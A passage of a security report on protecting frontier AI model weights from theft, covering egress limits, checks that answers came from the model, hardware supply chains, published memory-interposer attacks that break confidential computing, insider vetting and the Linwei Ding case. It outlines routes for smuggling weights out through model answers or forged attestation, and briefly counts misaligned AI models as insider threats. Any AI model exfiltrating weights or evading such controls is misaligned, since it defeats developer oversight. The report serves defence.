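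A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that the thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform fairly well at that precision. One trillion parameters then take up 500 GB. Many models also contain groups of weights called "experts", only some of which are active for each token, and a quarter of the model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Since someone may find other ways to shrink the file, RAND recommends setting the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

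| Permitted outbound rate | 1 TB | 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | 100 GB (RAND's safety margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

Compressing the weights weakens an egress rate limit, but a company can respond by lowering the permitted rate. Much smaller models with dangerous capabilities would be a more serious problem, and RAND accepts that they might make rate limits impractical.

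The last row of the table is one of RAND's examples for researchers' machines at SL3, where it suggests releasing less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. At 400 kilobytes per hour, a machine can release 3.5 GB a year, well within that limit for a 1 TB model. RAND's other, much looser example gives each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and caps the number of accounts at, for instance, 50. Together those accounts could release 100 GB in two months and 600 GB in a year. A company should therefore set a limit for all accounts together and then divide it among them.

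The limit must also cover every way out of the protected zone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that weights can leave through the main network, the management network or covert channels. A slow internet link achieves little if the management controllers have a fast one. At SL4 and above, RAND wants hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to limit the combined rate of all continuous connections to something like 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. It also asks companies to test the barrier with software inside the protected zone that repeatedly tries to send data out.

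### When the answers can carry the weights

An egress limit works only if legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights, which may not be true of a popular service. Suppose the invented company from the previous section, with its 240 serving machines, sends its customers one million tokens a second at about two bytes each. At 2 MB a second, it would send 100 GB in 14 hours and 1 TB in 5.8 days. An attacker who controlled the serving machines could in principle send pieces of the weights file in place of answers, and the total traffic would look normal. Hiding the data in readable text would take longer, but a cap on the total volume of answers would not prevent the theft.

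RAND's SL4 limit would let the same service send out 5 percent of 1 TB a year, which is enough for about 800 tokens a second, but the service needs one million. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right for different systems, since a research cluster used by 50 people sends out little data and a public service sends out a great deal.

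Thiergart and colleagues resolve the conflict by designing an SL5 network with no components that the public can reach, because they expect the most capable models to be worth more for a company's own research than for sale to customers. They also suggest ways to send less data out of an enclave. For instance, the enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before releasing an answer, or release only a plan that less capable models outside then carry out. The draft says that a company needs other controls where the outputs are not much smaller than the weights.

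A company that does serve the public can set a separate limit for each machine or enclave. If each of the 240 machines can send only its share of the traffic, an attacker who controls one machine needs 139 days to send 100 GB, or 3.8 years to send 1 TB. With ten machines, the attacker needs 14 days to send 100 GB. An attacker who controls the orchestration software may control all 240 machines, which cuts the time for 100 GB back to 14 hours. Separate limits therefore work best when each group of machines has its own control system and administrators. Network hardware outside the servers must enforce the limits, because an attacker who controls a server can switch off any limit that runs on it.

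Limits on each customer's account help in a similar way. RAND gives 100 tokens a second per credential as an example for SL3. At two bytes per token, a single account would need about 158 years to receive 1 TB. A thousand accounts would need 58 days for 1 TB and six days for 100 GB, so the company also has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. RAND includes such comparisons across users in its monitoring measures for SL3.

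Another approach is to check that the answers came from the model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. A separate checker with the question, the weights and the same random numbers can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. Small differences remain because accelerators do not always round numbers the same way. An attacker can hide data only within those differences, since any other change produces a token the model would not have chosen.

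Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a check of this kind in 2025 on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent. They calculated that this would slow a theft more than 200-fold. The same slowdown on the invented service would stretch the time to send 1 TB from 5.8 days to more than three years, and sending 100 GB would take almost four months. The slowdown might be different for a much larger model spread over many machines.

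The checker needs its own copy of the weights, which adds to the inventory, and it must run on machines that the attacker does not control. The company also has to record the random numbers behind each answer. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. The company can reduce the computation further by checking only a sample. But if the company sends answers before checking them, it will discover a theft only after some of the data has left. The method also cannot detect a customer who trains an imitation of the model on its answers, because those answers are genuine.

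### What companies say they have deployed

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to model weights, stricter procedures for changing software and a rule that staff computers and other endpoints may run only approved programs. Anthropic presented these as established good practice. It considered another measure more specific to model weights: "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights.

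OpenAI appears to have focused more on where data can go. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had begun blocking its systems' internet connections unless they were explicitly approved. Such a policy closes many routes by which data could leave, but it does not limit how much data can pass through an approved connection, including the one that carries answers to customers.

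This description of the defences comes from Anthropic itself. The protections are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to RAND's OC3. In the report accompanying the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect and that it expected to correct it with experience.

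## The physical surface: buildings, hardware and confidential computing

Software controls work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware that runs them. Someone who can touch a server may be able to remove a drive, attach a device or swap a part for an altered one. A company therefore needs to know who handled each machine before it arrived, who can physically access it while it runs and where its parts go afterwards.

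### From the factory to the shredder

A new server holds no weights, so an attacker who gets to it before the model is loaded can only prepare for a later attack. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other security mechanisms. IAPS warns that an attacker could also alter cables, cooling equipment and power systems before they are installed. Once a server has loaded the model, physical access can also yield weights or keys directly.

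| Stage | Who can touch the hardware | What the contact could yield | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Staff of the chip, memory and board makers and their subcontractors | A hidden change that gives access later | Vetted suppliers, tamper protection in the chip's design |
| Shipping and storage | Carriers, customs officers, warehouse staff | An altered or substituted part | Tamper-evident packaging, inspection on arrival |
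| Installation | System integrators, cabling crews, the landlord's staff | An extra device on the machine or its management network | Supervised work, acceptance tests, a record of every cable |
| Operation and repair | Technicians, the manufacturer's engineers | Drives that hold weights, keys in memory, an untested spare part | Repair orders, tests on spares, no return of failed drives |
| Disposal | Technicians, transport firms, recyclers | Data on drives, passwords in management controllers | Destruction of the keys and then of the parts |

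Repairs are difficult to control because hardware fails often, so technicians constantly have legitimate reasons to open machines. If every server case had an alarm, ordinary work would set off most of the alarms, so the operator has to match each opening with a repair order and investigate any that has none. Spare parts need the same tests as new machines, because an attacker who couldn't tamper with the original delivery may be able to alter a replacement.

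Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, so a failed accelerator that goes back to the manufacturer normally carries no weights. Drives keep their contents, and a broken one may not respond to an erase command. The company should encrypt drives from the first day, so that destroying the key makes the data unreadable even on a drive that no longer works. It should also keep failed drives, even if the warranty calls for their return. Management controllers store passwords and network settings separately, so technicians have to clear or destroy that storage as well.

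### Testing what arrives

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host server cannot read protected memory, that the accelerator produces valid proofs of its identity and software, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. For critical hardware in general, they call for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

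Testing a sample will usually reveal a design fault, because every unit has it, but is much less likely to reveal a few altered units. The invented company from the earlier sections has 240 serving machines with eight accelerators each, or 1,920 accelerators in total. If an attacker has altered one accelerator and the company tests 100 at random, the chance that the sample includes the altered one is about 5 percent. If the attacker has altered 20, the chance of including at least one is about 66 percent. The test must also recognise the alteration, and it would miss a backdoor that stays inactive during testing. Companies can automate the functional tests and run them on every machine, leaving only the slow physical inspections to a sample.

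Testing cannot replace control over suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. They also want more than one source for critical parts where the market allows it, though for AI hardware it often doesn't. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that buyers have less bargaining power because there are few important vendors.

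A buyer who wants a security feature in an accelerator has to ask for it before the manufacturer completes the chip's design, which can be years before delivery. The US government's Trusted Foundry program, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts. IAPS adds that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and recommends that Western governments identify these dependencies and move the production elsewhere.

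### Leased halls, contractors and building controls

A company that owns its data centre can decide who enters. In a leased hall, the landlord usually controls the outer doors, guards, power and cooling, while the tenant controls the machines. Other tenants may be on the other side of a wall or share the space under a raised floor. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its review to data centres with one owner and one tenant, and warned that other ownership models make the problem considerably more complicated.

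The lease can reduce the risk if it allows the tenant its own locks, cameras and alarms, and requires the landlord to list everyone who holds a master key and give notice before its staff enter. A customer who rents machines from a cloud provider has less control and must usually rely on the provider's procedures and audit reports.

Electricians, cooling engineers and fire inspectors also need regular access. The company can escort them, but it can also reduce how often they need to come near the servers by putting pumps, electrical switchgear and filters outside the secure area. Liquid cooling makes this harder because its pipes run into the racks, where technicians have to repair any leaks.

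The computers that run power, cooling and other building equipment are called *operational technology*. They hold no weights, but an attacker who controls them can cause an outage or damage hardware by letting it overheat. If they share a network with the servers' management controllers, the attacker can also use them as a route to the weights. An attack can reach these computers through the physical surface, such as when a contractor plugs an infected laptop into a cooling unit, or through the logical surface, such as when an attacker uses the manufacturer's remote login to the same unit.

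The main safeguard is a separate network for building equipment. A one-way link can send temperature and power readings to server operators, and manufacturers' remote access can stay off except during approved work. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share. Fire systems need particular attention because safety rules may require doors to unlock during an alarm, so guards need a plan for protecting the hall while people leave.

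### The construction rules of the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft takes its construction rules from the US government's Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. All hardware on the SL5 network, including terminals in remote offices, has to be in a Red Zone.

The right-hand column below is this report's judgement about ordinary commercial practice. Thiergart and colleagues do not rate how difficult each rule would be to meet.

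| Requirement | Could a large commercial data centre meet it? |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, including around openings for air, power and fire suppression | In a new building, yes. A hall with mesh cages or shared floor and ceiling spaces would need major reconstruction |
| No windows, except fixed and shielded ones that safety codes require | Yes, in most machine halls |
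| Sound insulation to a set grade | Yes in offices, harder around large air openings |
| Interlocking doors at every entry and exit, with multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person | Yes, and many sites already have similar doors |
| Sensors on all entry points and motion detection inside | Yes |
| Alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes | Yes, with guards on site at all hours |
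| Hardened and alarmed conduit for enclave cables that leave the Red Zone | Yes between nearby buildings, but not over long distances |
| No wireless or video-conferencing equipment | Yes, though technicians lose mobile phones and remote video support |

Interlocking doors form a small chamber in which one door stays locked while the other is open. This stops an intruder from following an employee through. Thiergart and colleagues require conduit for all traffic from a Weight Enclave, even if the company has encrypted it, whereas the government standard requires it only for unencrypted traffic. For connections between sites, they want two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

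Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the room's secret material is kept in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within five minutes if it is accessible outside them. Servers that answer requests all night cannot be locked in a safe, so they appear to fall under the five-minute rule. Encrypted backup drives in a safe could qualify for 15 minutes.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes one of the hardware attacks discussed below as taking three minutes, so even a five-minute response to an alarm on the last door could be too slow. The draft also calls for fences, building access controls and controlled areas around the Red Zone, which can raise the alarm sooner. A technician who is supposed to be there will not trigger any of these alarms.

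Thiergart and colleagues give no estimate of construction costs. IAPS reports that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. This matters because the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is hardly enough time to rebuild their halls.

The cost will depend heavily on whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building and on which parts of ICD 705 apply, both of which are unsettled. A company concerned only with the theft of weights and keys can adopt fewer parts of ICD 705 than one that also wants to protect research ideas or prevent sabotage. Sound insulation, for instance, matters more where researchers talk than in an unoccupied machine hall. The programme for a July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) includes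 a talk on AI705, a proposed adaptation of ICD 705 to frontier AI data centres.

### Confidential computing step by step

A secure building keeps outsiders away from the machines, but the people who run them still have access. Confidential computing is meant to let a company use a machine without trusting its operator. The hardware creates a protected area called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which other software on the machine cannot read.

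On current server processors, the protected area is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor does not have. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

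*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its accelerators. Together with the root of trust that Thiergart and colleagues require, the process has six steps:

1. *Root of trust.* The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. The accelerator uses the key to prove its identity, and the host server cannot read it.
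2. *Measured start-up.* The accelerator checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and records a digital fingerprint of what it loads.
3. *Attestation.* The accelerator signs a report containing its measurements, and the processor signs one about the confidential virtual machine. A remote verifier checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the software is the version the company approved.
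4. *Key release.* If the reports pass, the company's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights to the confidential virtual machine. The accelerator also withholds the keys for its own encrypted connections until the checks succeed.
5. *Encrypted links.* The weights travel in encrypted form between the processor and the accelerators, and from one accelerator to another.
6. *Isolated memory.* The accelerator decrypts the weights to compute on them, and blocks the host from reading the memory that holds them.

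The protection that confidential computing provides depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its link to the processor but not its own memory or the direct links between accelerators. H100s therefore have to exchange protected data through the host, which is slower. The same paper says that the B100 generation encrypts both the memory and the direct links. It has no measurements of the performance overhead on B100s because no cloud provider yet offered them with confidential computing.

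Thiergart and colleagues see a remaining weakness in Blackwell, the accelerator generation that includes the B100. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), so an attacker who breaks the TEE can undermine the accelerator's protection too. The researchers want accelerators to control their own memory and block access even from a fully compromised host. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this by removing the host processor from the components the company must trust.

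### What the vendors exclude

A vendor's threat model lists the attackers that its product is meant to resist. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's system, the company's threat model includes an attacker who controls the host and can reach the accelerator through the baseboard management controller. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or memory. It also doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available, since anyone who controls the host can switch the machine off.

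Intel and AMD also exclude attackers with physical access to the memory from their threat models. They say customers should run these processors in data centres whose operators provide physical security. This is reasonable for a company that uses its own building, but much less helpful to one that bought confidential computing because it did not trust the operator.

### Three attacks on server memory

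In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these protections. All three use an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacks exploit a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key.

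| Attack | Equipment cost | Access the attacker needs | Products affected | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | No more than $1,000 | Contact with the server's memory | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of protected data, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | Brief contact with the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel, attestation on AMD |
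| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Contact with a memory module, and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the interposers for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but that Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers think rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or law enforcement could carry out such an attack. The researchers also mention tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping, so the acceptance tests should cover memory as well as processors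 and accelerators.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most important of the three for model weights. The researchers say that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and that a hobbyist can now carry out the attack with second-hand parts. They extracted an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted, and could use the key to sign false reports for any computer.

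They then used the false reports against NVIDIA's confidential computing. Their machine ran AI workloads without any protection, but passed the check by presenting an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA accelerator as its own. The check relied on the processor's report, so they did not need to break the accelerator.

An attacker may therefore never need to enter the developer's data centre. He can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and present the server as a genuine protected machine. If the developer's key service accepts any machine with a valid attestation report, it will send him the key that decrypts the weights.

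### Replies from Intel and AMD

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to fully protect against physical attackers. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but not as a remedy for attacks like WireTap, which only read encrypted memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the newer attack of that name affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and does not change the company's position.

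AMD took the same view in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to the Battering RAM team, saying it planned no mitigations because the attack was outside its threat model. It gave the same answer to TEE.fail a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so an ordinary update would not solve the problem. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version can protect up to a terabyte, which a large service needs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

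AMD has been more willing to release fixes where firmware could help. Its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the processor's built-in security chip. AMD considered this outside its threat model too, but released fixes for several generations of its server processors before publishing the notice in August 2026. Customers should therefore install such updates even when the vendor calls the attack out of scope.

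### Proving who controls a machine

Attestation shows that a report came from a genuine processor, but it does not show who has physical access to that processor. The remedy is to release keys only to machines on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend either checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility or listing individual processors known to be in one.

Sakurai's system uses the second approach. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. A verifier checks the normal attestation report and compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. A report from another machine fails because the identifiers differ. A stolen attestation key does not help the attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The organisation can cancel a certificate itself when it sells a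 machine or suspects a compromise.

In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only with that company's processors. Any owner can certify its machines under Intel's scheme, while AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

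These checks stop an attacker from passing off his own server as the developer's. They don't protect against someone who attacks a machine on the approved list, and Sakurai explicitly leaves out poor physical security and altered hardware from suppliers. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on how secure the building and the purchasing process are.

### Attacks that need only software

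Researchers have also found attacks that fall inside the vendors' threat models. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, published in 2026, let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and required no physical access. *Staleus* (2026) describes a second way for a malicious hypervisor to gain full access to an AMD confidential virtual machine that has passed attestation.

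Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Each key depends on both this secret and the version of the processor's security software, so an attacker with the secret could create the key for the latest version and make an outdated machine appear up to date. Shen and Qin describe the attack as software-only. AMD's August notice credits Shen for a flaw that AMD says requires physical access, so the two flaws may be different.

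### Which attackers confidential computing stops

Confidential computing stops an attacker who controls the host's software but cannot touch the machine, unless he can exploit an unfixed flaw in the processor's protection. Such attackers include a cloud administrator who tries to read the weights remotely and an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. A crash dump of the host's memory would contain only encrypted data. For the invented company, this would remove a large risk, because 150 administrators look after its serving machines and many may never need to open one.

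Confidential computing does not stop an attacker who exploits the software inside the protected area. If the company had approved a version of the Triton inference server with the flaws that Wiz found, that version would have passed attestation. Confidential computing also does not limit what leaves in the model's answers, so the company still needs egress limits and the other controls on its software.

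Someone who can reach the motherboard may be able to defeat confidential computing with equipment that costs under $1,000. Amateurs, RAND's lowest grade of attacker (OC1), can afford this but lack the skill and access. The first grade that poses a serious risk is OC3, which includes insiders. TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and administrator rights. A technician who can open the server may also have those rights, or may work with someone who does. Assigning the two kinds of access to different people makes the attack harder, as does having a second person present whenever someone opens a machine.

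Attackers at OC4 and OC5 may also be able to alter hardware before delivery or open a chip in a laboratory. Current products are not designed to withstand either attack. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that detect such tampering, and suggest that the devices could respond by erasing their secrets. The researchers do not know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

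## The personnel surface: employees, contractors and vetting

A technician with a valid repair order doesn't set off an alarm, and an engineer with permission to copy the weights doesn't break any access rule by copying them. A company therefore needs to know which people have such access, what could lead them to help an attacker, and how much it can lawfully find out about them.

### Six groups with access

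| Group | Access that matters | Who normally vets them | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The models they train and study, and the ideas behind them | The developer | Restricted interfaces, isolated rooms |
| Infrastructure engineers | Servers, storage, keys and the software that runs on them | The developer | Permissions that expire, approval by a second person |
| Cloud and data centre staff | Host machines, management networks and the hardware | The provider or landlord | Confidential computing, separate staff for software and hardware |
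| Chip vendors' support staff | Firmware, diagnostic tools and crash reports | The vendor | Supervised sessions, removal of sensitive data from reports |
| Contractors | Whatever the job requires, from source code to cooling pipes | The contracting firm | Escorts, accounts that end with the contract |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes without their safeguards | Their own institute or firm | Testing through an interface instead of on a copy |

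The developer hires only the first two groups. Thiergart and colleagues propose applying the same vetting levels to outside developers' staff and requiring a constant escort for any vendor's engineer not vetted to the highest level. The escort has to understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

Former employees retain their knowledge after they lose their accounts. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees to obtain research ideas.

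### Five kinds of insider

A *volunteer* decides alone to take something, for money, out of anger or for a cause. Vetting at hiring may find nothing because the motive can develop years later. The best controls are narrow access and monitoring of behaviour as well as computers. NIST says in its guidance on insider threats that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues. It recommends a team from several disciplines, with access to personnel records and legal advice.

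A *recruited* insider starts as an ordinary employee whom someone wins over, often gradually. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery and seduction as separate attack vectors. Staff can report approaches early if the company explains what they look like and doesn't punish anyone for reporting them. Rules requiring staff to disclose foreign contacts and second jobs give the company disclosures it can check.

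A *coerced* insider acts under threat, perhaps of harm to relatives in another country. More background checks would do little for this person. They need a confidential way to ask for help and a quick transfer away from sensitive work without losing pay. Requiring two people for sensitive operations also helps, because the threatened employee can truthfully say that they can't do it alone.

A *planted* insider applies for the job on an attacker's behalf. Vetting before hiring matters most for this kind of insider. American prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean workers who got remote jobs at US companies under false identities. Meeting them in person and independently checking their past employers might have exposed them. A state can also send someone with a real name and a genuine career, whom an employer has little chance of detecting.

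A *careless* insider helps attackers without intending to, for example by discussing unpublished work at a conference. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, director of the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on model weights, described a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. He was certain that if one were left on a technology company's cable shelf, someone would use it. Training helps, but the company can also supply approved cables and disable unneeded ports.

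Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as a distinct insider threat, but leave the specific measures to later drafts.

### How many people a company can trust

Nevo doubted that any head of an AI company could name 50 employees and be 98 percent sure that each would not steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none would is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The table extends his calculation to other group sizes, including the invented company's 260 administrators and the 95 who remained after consolidation. The last column applies if a theft requires two people to cooperate.

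| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 95 | 85% | 57% |
| 260 | More than 99% | 97% |

The 2 percent is a guess, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which would be false if a dispute angered a whole team. The last column also overstates the danger, because two dishonest people would have to find each other and have access to the same operation.

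The calculation is still useful for comparing remedies. Halving the group from 50 to 25 lowers the chance that it includes at least one thief to about 40 percent, and so does raising confidence in each of the 50 from 98 to 99 percent. The reduction in group size is easier to verify, because a company can count the people on its access list but has no reliable way to measure whether a new background check has raised its confidence in them by that much.

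### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his indictment in March 2024, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, while prosecutors presented evidence of over 2,000 pages at trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that Ding had stolen details of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. Model weights are not on that list, but the designs describe the kind of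 system that trains and serves models.

Google had software to detect such transfers. A Google security manager testified that Ding got around it by copying and pasting the data in a way that removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors also alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Comparing badge records with the location of his network connections might have revealed his absence.

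The indictment gives prosecutors' account of how Google found out. In early December 2023, Google detected a separate upload that Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. This outside information prompted Google to search the logs of his past network activity, where it found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one.

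In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the government the secrets. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing.

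On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* reports $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

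At sentencing, the judge called the theft systematic and brazen, but in his August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An insider trained by an intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch than this engineer, who advertised his employer's technology to investors.

### An allegation from 2025

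In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that he copied confidential files shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, tried to hide the copying, and admitted taking files when the company confronted him. In early September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the status quo until the court can hear both sides, and is not a finding that he stole anything.

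The timing alleged in the complaint resembles part of the Ding case, in which Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Companies can review a departing employee's transfers, but Ding's uploads had begun more than a year and a half earlier, so a review of the last month's logs would have missed them.

### Ideas in memory, weights on a disk

Ding took documents, which are too long to memorise but small enough to upload. At RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, an insider could upload ten megabytes of documents in 25 hours, but a terabyte of weights would take centuries. Reading out a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years. An insider who wants the weights must therefore use a network connection or a storage device, and a company can control both.

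Research ideas have no such protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some insights fit into a few sentences, and staff may need to share them widely to use them. The report lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of people in conversation and looking at a screen over someone's shoulder.

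Ideas can also be worth more than a single model. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A thief can apply a new training method to several generations of models, but needs hardware, data and engineers to do so, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately.

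| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Files and machine memory | Code, documents, conversations and people's heads |
| How an insider can remove them | Over a network or on a device | By remembering them |
| Main way to limit the loss | Fewer copies and strict egress limits | Fewer people who know the complete idea |
| What remains after someone leaves | Nothing, if no copy left with them | Everything they remember |

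The main defence for ideas is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their work requires. This can slow research, because people can't combine ideas they haven't heard. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and think that protecting ideas will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights will. They accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

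An employee or contractor could memorise an encryption key that protects the weights, or write it on a slip of paper, because a 256-bit key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal. The company should keep keys in hardware that uses them without ever displaying them.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases vetting on a person's access. It assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, with a yearly review of each assignment. It leaves the exact definitions to a separate document.

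| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, rescreening every 18 months, periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More intensive than SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
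| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, rescreening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

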